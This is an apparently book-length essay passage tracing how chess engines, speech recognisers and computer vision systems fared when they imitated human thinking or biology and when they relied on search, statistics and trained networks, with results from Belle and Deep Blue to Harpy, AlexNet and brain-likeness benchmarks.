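Other selective programs did compete, and Chaos was one of the best. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it examined only about 50 positions a second, or 10,000 per move, because its programmers preferred to evaluate each one carefully. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories, took the opposite approach and used special circuits to generate moves and score positions. By 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

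Chaos and Belle tied for first place at the 1980 world computer chess championship in Linz and played one more game to decide the title. Belle won by checkmate on move 41. Marsland calls this win perhaps the best evidence up to then that a deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

One game is weak evidence, however. Chess Programming Wiki's *WCCC 1980* shows that Chaos had matched Belle's score over the four regular rounds and had beaten Kaissa, the 1974 champion, at a tiny fraction of Belle's speed, so selection clearly helped. Chaos was also not a close imitation of a master, since it examined 10,000 positions per move and de Groot's master had considered 44.

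Fast search was cheap as well as strong. Chaos ran on an Amdahl mainframe, while Belle needed only a small DEC computer and its own circuits, according to Game-AI Forum's *3rd World Computer Chess Championship*. In 1982 Belle, a $17,000 machine, beat Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer. That result mainly shows the value of purpose-built circuits. Cray Blitz had started out with selective search, but its programmers dropped it once they had a faster computer, because the time it saved was often not worth the risk. These prices cover only the machines, and it is harder to say which approach took more years of programming.

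### What Deep Blue took from masters

Feng-hsiung Hsu writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one of his early goals was to see what would happen if somebody made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. Deep Blue, which he and his colleagues built at IBM, examined an average of 200 million positions a second, 1,250 times as many as Belle. It used 480 custom chess chips, 16 for each of the 30 computers in an IBM supercomputer. In May 1997 it beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match.

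Deep Blue's designers strongly emphasized search extensions, which follow important lines further than the rest. For example, if the value of a position depends almost entirely on one move, a program can examine that move more deeply, because an error there would carry through to the final score. Extensions let a fast machine pursue forcing lines to a sensible stopping point, one of the advantages Shannon had wanted from type B, without having to ignore other moves.

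The machine also contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. In slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, the team described chip speed as secondary. They aimed to build in every evaluation term from chess books and to add terms for every known weakness of computers. The terms, which people chose and wrote by hand, covered such things as piece values, king safety and the ability to make threats. The designers also used a database of grandmaster games to help with the opening.

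Deep Blue's designers borrowed selectively from human players, roughly as the Wrights did from birds. They used much of what masters know about positions, but not how masters decide which moves to consider. Looking ahead also has a human precedent, since Shannon noted that players work through lines move by move and then judge the resulting position.

### AlphaZero and the return of selective search

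Twenty years later, selective search returned in a program that was not based on a theory of how masters think. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights, and it learned by playing against itself. For any position, the network estimates who is likely to win and which moves are worth examining. After a few hours of training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading program with a handwritten evaluation, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The short training time understates the computation involved, because DeepMind used some 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games.

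AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish. The researchers called this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search" and traced the idea to Shannon. AlphaZero's network gave it a reliable way to choose which moves to consider, which type B programs had lacked. It learned to do this without studying human games, and it discovered the 12 most popular human openings by itself. Its search is human-like only in comparison with Stockfish, since it still examined nearly five million positions a minute.

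Learning also worked where handwritten rules had failed. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had written a good rule for scoring Go positions, so programs had to learn one from recorded games or self-play. AlphaZero used one design to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), whereas earlier programmers had written separate evaluation rules for each game.

Stockfish's developers then adopted learned evaluation too, keeping the fast search but scoring positions with a small neural network. The old handwritten evaluation was about 250 points weaker on Elo, the chess rating scale, according to a copy of the project's wiki posted as *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*. A lead of that size means an expected score of about 81 per cent. The developers deleted the old evaluation in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

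Fast engines have become more selective too. Regan credits much of their progress to "late move reductions", in which a program searches the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. This carries some of the same risk as type B, because a good move can look poor in a shallow search.

By 2026 engines were far stronger than human players. Regan puts the highest human rating at 2882, reached by Magnus Carlsen in 2014, and rates computers far above 3000. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and on the best machines it can search more than 500 million positions a second. Stockfish 19, released later that year, gained up to 44 more points.

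The usual runner-up to Stockfish is Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In the February forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Rebel (2026) noted that Stockfish had beaten Leela in each of the last six finals of TCEC, a leading engine championship. He also asked whether the hardware was fair, since Stockfish could use 512 processor threads and Leela had eight graphics cards. Part of Stockfish's strength comes from Leela, because Stockfish's developers train its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network.

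### What the imitators had copied

The timing of results in chess supports premise 1. Belle earned a US master rating in 1983 and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, while no program built to think like a master came close to either result in that period. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later used chess as an example of how methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge.

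The losing approach in chess relied on a theory of how masters think, which programmers had put together from introspection and experiments like de Groot's. His records show that players of very different strengths analyse positions in much the same form, but the stronger ones look at better moves. This suggests that the theory was not enough because a program can reproduce the form of a master's analysis and still lack most of the skill, which lies in knowing which moves to look at. Masters find this knowledge hard to put into words, and Botvinnik left out even the easily stated parts because they were too obvious to him. AlphaZero's network acquired a comparable skill through training, without anyone having to explain it.

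Nobody tried to copy a player's brain. Even the programs later trained to imitate particular players learned from records of their moves. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, the builders of an emulation would not need to know how a grandmaster chooses moves, so Pioneer's failure is little reason to think an emulation would fail. But emulation would be a very poor way to get strong chess, because a faithful emulation of the best player in the world, running at human speed, would lose to a free copy of Stockfish on an old laptop.

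## Speech recognition: statistics against models of hearing and language

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Some researchers built programs around a theory of how listeners understand language, with rules for sounds, words and grammar. Others modelled the ear so that a program would start from something like the signals that reach the brain. From the early 1980s, statistical methods, which learned mostly from recordings, began to displace both approaches. Speech is a useful test of premise 1 because researchers ran two rival designs on the same sentences and measured errors and running costs.

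### The speech understanding project of 1971–1976

In 1971 a study group chaired by the computer scientist Allen Newell set targets for a five-year programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. By 1976 a machine was to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar. It had to misunderstand fewer than 10 per cent of sentences, using about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A wrong word did not count as an error if the machine still understood the request. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, calls the plan highly ambitious, since almost nobody had worked on connected speech before.

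Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built two of the main systems. One was Hearsay-II, whose design followed a theory of listening. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe speaking as a series of steps from an intention, through grammar and words, to sound, and presume that a listener reverses those steps. Hearsay-II therefore had separate programs for syllables, words, phrases and so on, which wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard" for the others to build on. If one part of a recording could be "till" or "tell", and a later part "rings" or "brings", there were four possible phrases, from "till Bob rings" to "tell Bob brings". A scheduler decided which guesses to pursue first.

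HWIM (for "Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, had a broadly similar structure and answered questions about travel plans.

Harpy, the other Carnegie Mellon system, searched a network built in advance. A computer spent 13 hours combining the grammar, the pronunciations of every word and the rules for how neighbouring words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes. Each path through the network represented a permitted sentence as a series of sounds. Harpy compared a recording with the network from left to right and dropped any path whose score fell too far behind the best. This method, called beam search, typically checked only about 3 per cent of the nodes.

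These were the results in 1976, including those of a fourth system, from the System Development Corporation (SDC):

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech | Words the grammar allowed next, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 | 33 or 46 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |

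HWIM and the SDC system had harder tasks, because their grammars allowed many more words at each point in a sentence. But Harpy and Hearsay-II ran on the same task and test data, and Harpy made about half as many errors with a third of the computation. The size of the accuracy gap is uncertain, since Hearsay-II's 9 per cent error rate represents two errors in 22 sentences.

Erman and colleagues attribute Harpy's lead to three causes. Harpy was so efficient that it could keep unpromising paths for longer, which made it less likely to discard the right one. (Type B chess programs had suffered from the same kind of error.) It also had better rules for how sounds change where words meet, though Hearsay-II could have used those too. Finally, its builders had tuned it much more thoroughly, partly because test runs took less computation.

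Harpy was only a partial departure from imitation. It used the same task grammar and first stage of sound analysis as Hearsay-II, and people had written its rules by hand. Its builders gave up the separate expert modules that worked out the sentence together. Newell later analysed Harpy as a possible model of how people understand speech.

Some of Harpy's design came from a more statistical program called Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in 1974. Over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51 per cent of sentences wrong, while Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, got 69 per cent wrong. But Dragon searched every path and ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I. *The Harpy speech recognition system*, the abstract of Bruce Lowerre's thesis, explains that Harpy grew out of a comparison of these two programs. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities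 of moving from one state to the next, and it searched only the best few paths. In 1976, this simplified version of the statistical design beat Hearsay-II on both accuracy and speed.

### Choosing the most probable sentence

IBM set up a speech group in 1972, partly for commercial reasons. Jelinek (2009) recalls a fear that IBM's business would dry up, and says somebody pointed out that speech recognition would need a lot of computing. Frederick Jelinek had trained in information theory, Shannon's mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels. Juang and Rabiner (2011) explain in *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* that he treated speech recognition as a problem of this kind. The sentence was the message, the sound was a noisy version of it, and the machine had to work out which message was most likely.

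Let A be the recorded sound and W a possible sequence of words. The machine should choose the W with the highest probability given the sound, written P(W|A). It is hard to estimate this directly, but Bayes' rule breaks it into parts:

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the machine can ignore it and choose

Ŵ = the W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W)

P(A|W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce this sound. P(W) is the probability that someone would say W at all.

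To estimate P(A|W), developers used hidden Markov models. Rabiner and Juang (2004), in *Statistical Methods for the Recognition and Understanding of Speech*, describe a typical system. Software measures the sound every 10 milliseconds and turns each measurement into a list of numbers, a<sub>t</sub>. Developers train a model for each of about 50 basic sounds of English, then join these models into words and the words into sentences. Each basic sound is usually a chain of three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. At every time step the model either stays in its present state or moves to the next, with a certain probability, and each state makes some measurements more likely than others. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the measurements. If s is one possible sequence of states, then

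P(A|W) = the sum, over every possible s, of the product over t of P(s<sub>t</sub>|s<sub>t−1</sub>) × P(a<sub>t</sub>|s<sub>t</sub>)

Summing over every s allows for fast and slow speakers, because a drawn-out vowel keeps the model in the same state for longer. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to make a set of recordings with known words more likely.

An N-gram model estimates P(W) by counting word sequences in a large body of text. It assumes that the probability of a word depends only on the previous N − 1 words. With N = 2, the probability of "cream" after "ice" is the number of times "ice cream" occurs in the text divided by the number of times "ice" occurs.

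Here is a toy example with invented probabilities. Somebody says "buy ice cream", and the machine compares that with "buy I scream", which sounds almost the same. Suppose that P("buy") at the start of a sentence is 0.001 and that the other word probabilities are:

- "ice" after "buy": 0.002; "cream" after "ice": 0.3
- "I" after "buy": 0.0005; "scream" after "I": 0.0001

Suppose also that the speaker was a little unclear, so the sound fits the wrong sentence three times better.

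| Candidate W | P(A\|W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy ice cream | 1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.001 × 0.002 × 0.3 = 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| buy I scream | 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.001 × 0.0005 × 0.0001 = 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>−18</sup> |

The machine outputs "buy ice cream" because it comes out 4,000 times more probable. It uses no grammar rules and no information about what ice cream is. A real system can't list every possible sentence, so it has to search for the most probable one. For decades, most systems used Harpy's beam search to do this.

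Many linguists disliked this method because they knew that no human language works like an N-gram model, in which a word depends only on the few before it. Jelinek joked that his speech recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) answer the linguists' objection by saying that the method only approximates language and makes no claim about what it is.

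Hand-written rules failed in speech for much the same reason as in chess. According to Hermansky (1998), in *Should recognizers have ears?*, researchers' knowledge of human speech was incomplete and sometimes wrong, so a loosely structured model that learned the rest from recordings did better. Zue argued in 1991, in *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning*, that success would depend on understanding how people communicate by speech and building that into suitable models, but the later record mostly went against him. Huang and colleagues credit most of the progress to statistical learning, supported by faster computers and far more recordings and text.

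Speech recognition also became cheap. In 1976 Reddy predicted that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years. It took longer, but by 2014 smartphones offered something much better at no extra charge. In 1992 AT&T began using speech recognition for collect calls and others that had needed an operator. Rabiner and Juang estimated that this saved about $300 million a year and eliminated about 6,600 jobs. However, the saving is relative to human operators, so it doesn't show how much cheaper a statistical system was than a machine built to imitate them.

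### Which facts about hearing helped

Attempts to model the ear were largely separate from this dispute over language, because a statistical recogniser can use measurements from any kind of sound analysis. Ordinary recognisers divided the sound into very short windows and measured the energy at different frequencies in each. Some researchers wanted to replace this step with a simulation of the ear. The 2011 review *Applying physiologically-motivated models of auditory processing to automatic speech recognition* covers the classic attempts of the 1980s. Richard Lyon modelled how the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, filters and compresses sound, and Oded Ghitza modelled the response of the auditory nerve.

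By 1998 models of hearing had still not won full acceptance. Hynek Hermansky, who had spent years trying to apply facts about hearing to speech recognisers, thought some of the tests had been unfair, because researchers usually put an ear model into a recogniser finely tuned for different measurements and tested it on clean laboratory recordings, where the standard method already worked well. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, similarly complains that when engineers have tuned the leading approach for years, almost anything sufficiently new will make results worse at first, so a field that accepts only immediate improvements will suppress new ideas.

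But Hermansky also blamed the modellers. Much of what was known about hearing came from experiments with artificial sounds, and some of it probably matters little for speech. More importantly, many modellers had misunderstood what the first stage of a recogniser is for. By one estimate, speech carries about 40,000 bits a second, while the same words in writing carry fewer than 60. Most of the rest reflects the speaker's voice, the room and the microphone, which a recogniser should discard, although a program that clones a voice has to keep the voice. He concluded that engineers should copy the ways in which hearing ignores information.

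One of these is coarse frequency resolution. Hermansky's method, perceptual linear prediction, smooths the spectrum of a sound, blurring details that listeners seem not to use. When he trained a recogniser on one person's speech and tested it on another's, it was most accurate when the smoothing left only two broad peaks in the spectrum. Finer detail made it less accurate, apparently because the detail reflected the individual speaker. The smoothed spectra of a person and a mynah bird producing the same sentence also looked much more alike than their conventional spectra did. But with plenty of training data, somewhat finer detail worked better, so the best setting depended on how much the recogniser could learn from the data.

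Listeners also use long stretches of sound. Conventional systems treated each window of 10 to 20 milliseconds as independent of its neighbours, but Hermansky argued that a recogniser needs about 200 milliseconds, roughly a syllable, to distinguish speech from noise. His RASTA filter keeps changes in the spectrum that happen between about 1 and 12 times a second, as those of speech do, and removes much slower or faster ones. A telephone line that muffles every word equally therefore has much less effect. Accuracy in tests on distorted speech was highest when the filter's memory spanned about a syllable. In recognisers built from models of single sounds, RASTA helped when the telephone line or microphone changed but could slightly reduce accuracy in good conditions.

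A third idea came from Harvey Fletcher, whose work suggested that people decode different frequency bands separately. On his account, the overall chance of error is the product of the chances in each band, so two bands that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time would together be wrong 4 per cent of the time. Hermansky and his colleagues built a recogniser with seven bands. When they used only two, its error rate rose from 4 to 7 per cent. When noise affected only some bands, a version of this design cut errors by about half on average, but it did not help when noise affected all of them.

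### Wings without flapping

In a 1996 article in *Speech Communication* replying to Hervé Bourlard, Hermansky and Nelson Morgan, Jelinek wrote that aeroplanes "do not flap wings but have wings nevertheless", and that of course researchers should try to build what they know of hearing and speech production into their systems. He is often quoted as saying only that aeroplanes don't flap their wings, as a reason for speech engineers to ignore biology. The full remark supports borrowing from biology, and it fits the history of flight better.

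Hermansky largely agreed. He wrote that progress should come from knowing the principle behind a process rather than from copying its appearance, and compared some ear models to the flapping wings of Icarus. He credited modern aviation to the Wrights and their contemporaries, who he said understood the physical force that holds birds up. His account makes the Wrights sound more theoretical than they were, since they relied on wind-tunnel measurements, an approach that has much in common with Jelinek's.

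Engineers sometimes arrived at the properties of hearing without copying them. RASTA began purely as an engineering fix for distortion. Misha Pavel and Hermansky later showed that it reproduces forward masking, in which a loud sound makes a quieter one harder to hear for about 200 milliseconds afterwards. Hermansky's group then used a statistical procedure to find the filters that best separated the basic sounds of speech in about half an hour of labelled telephone conversation. The procedure had no information about the ear, but the filters it produced were similar to RASTA, drew on at least 250 milliseconds of sound, and were consistent with recordings from the auditory cortex of mammals.

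In 2013 Hermansky, Jordan Cohen and Richard Stern extended this argument to the whole field, finding that techniques already widely used often matched well-known properties of human hearing. Bowers and Poeppel suggest a general reason, that the demands of a task can push engineering and biology towards similar solutions. Speech may be an especially favourable case because, Hermansky thinks, it evolved to suit the ear. If so, recordings of speech contain indirect evidence about hearing.

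Convergence makes it harder to count borrowings from nature, because a machine can resemble an ear without anyone having copied the ear. It also makes copying less valuable, since an engineer with enough recordings may find the useful properties anyway. But Hermansky argued in 1998 that building in a fact about hearing meant a recogniser didn't have to relearn it for each new task.

### Neural networks and human transcribers

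For a long time statistical recognisers were far less accurate than people. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared the two on six collections of speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on clear recordings of people reading aloud. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005), in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside*, noted that the first stage of processing had relied for decades on measurements from windows of 20 to 30 milliseconds.

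Around 2010, developers began using deep neural networks (networks with many layers) to score how well each piece of sound fitted each state of a hidden Markov model. Errors fell considerably. The networks also made some older processing unnecessary. Most earlier systems had measured energy in frequency bands spaced roughly like the ear's, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones (the mel scale). They then compressed these measurements to suit the statistical models of the time, losing information. Huang and colleagues report that researchers using neural networks went back to simpler measurements, such as the band energies themselves, and let the network learn useful patterns from them.

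Developers later trained single networks to do the whole conversion from sound to text. Such a network estimates P(W|A) directly, so it needs neither a hidden Markov model nor a separate count of word sequences. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their system, which still used hidden Markov models, had matched professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations. Both got just under 6 per cent of the words wrong. IBM researchers soon disputed this, because transcribers they had tested more carefully got only about 5 per cent wrong.

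Whisper, a network that OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours of recordings and their transcripts. It has no model of the cochlea or the auditory nerve, and no hand-written grammar. But its input is still band energies on the mel scale, which is based on human pitch perception, so even this end-to-end system uses one simple fact about hearing.

Detailed ear models remain useful for studying hearing itself. In 2001, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a model of the auditory nerve for predicting the limits of normal and impaired hearing. An accurate speech recogniser would be a poor substitute because it might not make the same mistakes as a person with a damaged ear.

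## Computer vision: from models of visual cortex to trained networks

Computer vision fits the slogan about aeroplanes worst of the four cases. The network that transformed the field in 2012 had a layout based on experiments on cats, and the systems it overtook drew much less on biology. But researchers had also built closer imitations of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, and those did not become the leading systems either.

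### Simple cells, complex cells and the Neocognitron

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats, but the neurons did not respond to the spots of light and dark they projected. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, describes how they had been listening to one neuron for hours when they inserted a slide with a black dot, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The neuron was responding to the faint moving line cast by the edge of the slide rather than to the dot, and only when the line lay at a particular angle.

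*Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes two kinds of neuron that Hubel and Wiesel went on to distinguish. A simple cell responds to a small patch of the scene. Light excites it in some regions of the patch and inhibits it in others, and adding up the light in each region gives a good prediction of its response to a new image. Most simple cells respond best to an edge at one angle and in one place. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but it responds to an edge at that angle anywhere in its patch. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* explains Hubel and Wiesel's suggestion that each simple cell receives signals from several earlier cells whose patches lie in a row. A complex cell would in turn receive signals from simple cells that prefer the same angle in neighbouring places.

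Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a computer program. In *Neocognitron* (1980), he hoped the program would give a clue to how the brain recognises patterns, which he thought physiological experiments alone could hardly reveal. He also had in mind a practical problem with the character readers of the time, which were faster than people but much less accurate. Most of them needed each character to be in exactly the right position.

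The Neocognitron has an input grid followed by three modules, each with a layer of "S-cells" (after simple cells) and a layer of "C-cells" (after complex cells). An S-cell detects one feature in a small area. Fukushima arranged the S-cells in planes, and all the cells in a plane detect the same feature in different places. A C-cell responds strongly if any one of a group of neighbouring S-cells does.

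A simplified example with a single row of pixels shows why this helps. Suppose the row reads 0 0 0 1 1, and each S-cell subtracts one pixel from the pixel to its right. The four S-cells give 0 0 1 0, where the 1 marks an edge. If each C-cell takes the larger output of two S-cells, the two C-cells give 0 1. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row reads 0 0 0 0 1 and the S-cells give 0 0 0 1, but the C-cells still give 0 1. Each module in the Neocognitron applies the same two steps to the output of the previous module, so its cells cover larger areas and respond to more complicated shapes, until each C-cell in the last module covers the whole image.

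The network learned without labels. Each time it was shown an image, the S-cells that responded most strongly in their neighbourhood strengthened their connections to the active inputs, and the other cells in the same plane copied the change. After many repetitions, each pattern activated just one cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared and even if its shape or size changed a little.

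Fukushima was already making some design choices without firm biological support. He conceded that nobody knew whether real synapses change in step like this. He also knew of experiments that contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, including some that found complex cells with direct connections from the brain's relay station for vision. He still used the scheme as an outline of the main flow of information.

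### Training with backpropagation

Modern convolutional networks keep the Neocognitron's layout. They slide small filters across the whole image, usually pool the results over neighbouring positions, and repeat this over many layers. They differ from the Neocognitron mainly in how they learn their filters.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained such a network with backpropagation. The network guesses what an image contains, and a formula turns the difference between the guess and the correct label into a single number, the error E. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much E would change if each weight w changed slightly. It adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

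w ← w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Fukushima's cells learned whichever features appeared often, whereas backpropagation makes every layer learn features that help predict the correct label. Backpropagation did not come from recordings of the cortex, and neuroscientists still argue about whether brains do anything similar.

LeCun's group tested the approach on handwritten digits from American postal codes. By 1990 their network rejected about 9 per cent of the digits as too unclear to classify and misread 1 per cent of the rest.

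### HMAX, a closer imitation

Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio of MIT stayed closer to the physiology with HMAX, a model of object recognition in the cortex that they published in 1999. Thomas Serre and others later extended it to photographs. The extended model has four main steps:

1. Fixed filters detect edges at several angles and sizes, which the researchers chose to resemble those that simple cells prefer.
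2. Each cell in the next layer takes the maximum over neighbouring positions and sizes, like a complex cell.
3. The model compares each part of the result, X, with a stored template, P, and scores the match as exp(−β‖X − P‖²). The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the two diverge, at a rate set by β. The templates are random pieces of earlier images that have passed through the first two steps.
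4. For each template, the model keeps the best match found anywhere in the image.

A conventional classifier then learns from labelled images which matches indicate which object. No error signal from the labels reaches the filters or templates.

HMAX did well for its time. In 2005 Serre, Wolf and Poggio tested it on Caltech 101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. After 30 training images per category, it classified about 42 per cent correctly, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. Later versions that kept some record of where each feature had appeared and discarded the less useful features reached about 56 per cent. In 2007 Serre, Aude Oliva and Poggio tested a version of the model and a group of people on whether a photograph contained an animal. The people, who saw each photograph for a fiftieth of a second, were right 80 per cent of the time, and the model was right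 82 per cent of the time.

However, Caltech 101 was a poor test of whether a model worked like the cortex. A crude model of only V1, the first area of the visual cortex, could match or beat the best systems of 2008 on it. The same model did badly on an apparently easier test with fewer categories, in which the objects varied more in position, size and angle.

### The 2012 ImageNet competition

ImageNet is a much larger collection of labelled photographs. In its annual competition, programs trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories and could make five guesses for each test image. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with about 60 million weights, later known as AlexNet. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

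The runner-up to AlexNet described small parts of each image with hand-designed formulas, summarised the descriptions statistically and passed them to a classifier. None of this imitated the cortex, so AlexNet, with its layers of local filters and pooling, was the more brain-like of the two. In the terms used for flight, AlexNet borrowed a principle, while HMAX came closer to copying the mechanism.

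The borrowed layout was not sufficient by itself, because it had existed since 1980 and had worked with backpropagation since 1989. The main change in 2012 was scale, made possible by a million labelled photographs and two graphics cards that trained the network in about six days. This resembles Kokotajlo's account of flight, in which the date depended on engines. HMAX could not improve with more data in a comparable way, because its filters were fixed and its templates were random.

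### Measuring likeness to the brain

Trained networks then proved to be better models of the visual cortex than those neuroscientists had designed for the purpose. *STSBench* (2026) credits Daniel Yamins and colleagues with the landmark finding that networks trained only to recognise objects were very good at predicting the activity of neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Later work found that the order of the layers matches the order of the brain areas, with early layers best predicting V1 and later ones IT. The trained networks outperformed older models, including HMAX, whose designers had built in what physiologists knew about the cortex. Networks with less of that knowledge built in, but trained on a demanding task, ended up more like the cortex.

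Brain-Score, a public benchmark, measures this kind of likeness. Researchers show the same images to a monkey and to a network, and record the monkey's neurons and the activity z of the network's units. They then fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from that activity:

ŷ = Wz + b

The version of the IT test described in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) uses 2,560 images and recordings from 168 electrodes. The researchers fit W and b on 90 per cent of the images, predict the responses to the rest, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and real responses. A neuron's response to the same image varies between showings, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers therefore divide the model's correlation by the highest correlation that the noise allows. If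 that maximum is 0.8 and the model reaches 0.6, its score is 0.75.

The score has a serious weakness, because a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers can predict brain responses well from a network that works quite differently from a brain. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that in some cases a trained network and one with random weights predict human brain responses about equally well, although they capture different aspects of those responses.

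### When accuracy and likeness came apart

For some years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted the responses of neurons better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this had stopped. They tested 135 networks on recordings from the IT cortex of two monkeys, and the networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. One network with 84.9 per cent accuracy predicted them no better than another with 74.3 per cent. The recordings were limited, with 14 images per monkey and about 95 neurons in total, all from areas identified by their response to faces. But three larger datasets on the Brain-Score website showed the same trend across 104 networks.

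This is probably because the networks had learned to rely on different features. The neurons responded strongly to faces, objects and things associated with faces, while the units that best matched them in a highly accurate network responded strongly to the background. To test this, Linsley and colleagues used data from an online game in which people had marked the parts of pictures that mattered for recognising them. They trained six networks to label images correctly while relying on the same parts. These networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the others, which suggests that the mismatch came more from the training than from the architecture.

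In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that networks matched neurons' responses better on Brain-Score as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, and less well as it rose further. At about 70 per cent, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In a separate analysis, a 2023 network that surpassed people at labelling ImageNet was no more like IT cortex than a small 2019 network designed for mobile phones.

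Other studies agree that likeness stopped keeping pace with accuracy, but not that it fell. The networks on Brain-Score differ in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 under controlled conditions, varying their size, design and number of training images. Likeness to neurons levelled off as training used more computation, while likeness in behaviour (whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do) kept rising. They fitted these curves, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by 10<sup>13</sup>:

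neurons: S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C<sup>−0.16</sup>

behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 × C<sup>−0.06</sup>

According to the curves, increasing the computation a thousandfold, from 10<sup>19</sup> operations to 10<sup>22</sup>, would raise the behaviour score from 0.39 to 0.60 but the neuron score only from 0.42 to 0.46. A network's mistakes can therefore become more like a primate's with little change in how closely its internal activity resembles a primate's.

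Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended this to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. Likeness levelled off in all of them. But among networks with at least 40 per cent accuracy, the more accurate ones still tended to be more brain-like, with a correlation of 0.67 for those trained on ImageNet. Some of the disagreement with Linsley's group is about method, because the 2025 paper drew its trend through the networks with the highest likeness at each level of accuracy, while Gokce and colleagues calculated their correlation from all of theirs. None of the networks in that correlation had trained on more than 1.4 million different images, so it provides little evidence about the most accurate ones. However, a dozen other networks, most trained on far more images, also fitted the levelling curves.

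Predictions of brain activity can still improve slightly as networks become very large. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, compared four sizes of one network design with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity rose from 0.096 for the smallest network to 0.107 for one with about 50 times as many weights.

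Small differences like these may mean little, because very different networks now get similarly high scores. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 networks with scans of ten people watching short videos. By the standard linear measure, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. The researchers then applied a stricter test, based on how similar each area of the visual cortex is to all the others. Each area has a characteristic pattern of similarity, which is much the same from person to person. A part of a network that truly resembled one area should show the same pattern, but parts of even the top-ranked networks often did not.

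The evidence that networks become less like the brain as their accuracy improves is mixed, because the result depends on which networks and recordings one counts. The evidence that greater accuracy no longer makes them much more like the brain is stronger, because critics of the first claim found this too.

### Transformers and artificial V1s

Vision transformers, which a Google team introduced in 2020, dropped most of what convolutional networks had taken from the cortex. A typical one cuts an image into 196 squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. In every layer, each square can draw on information from any other, however far apart, and the network calculates from the squares' contents how much weight to give each one. It has no small filters after the first step, no pooling, and no gradual widening of the area that each unit covers.

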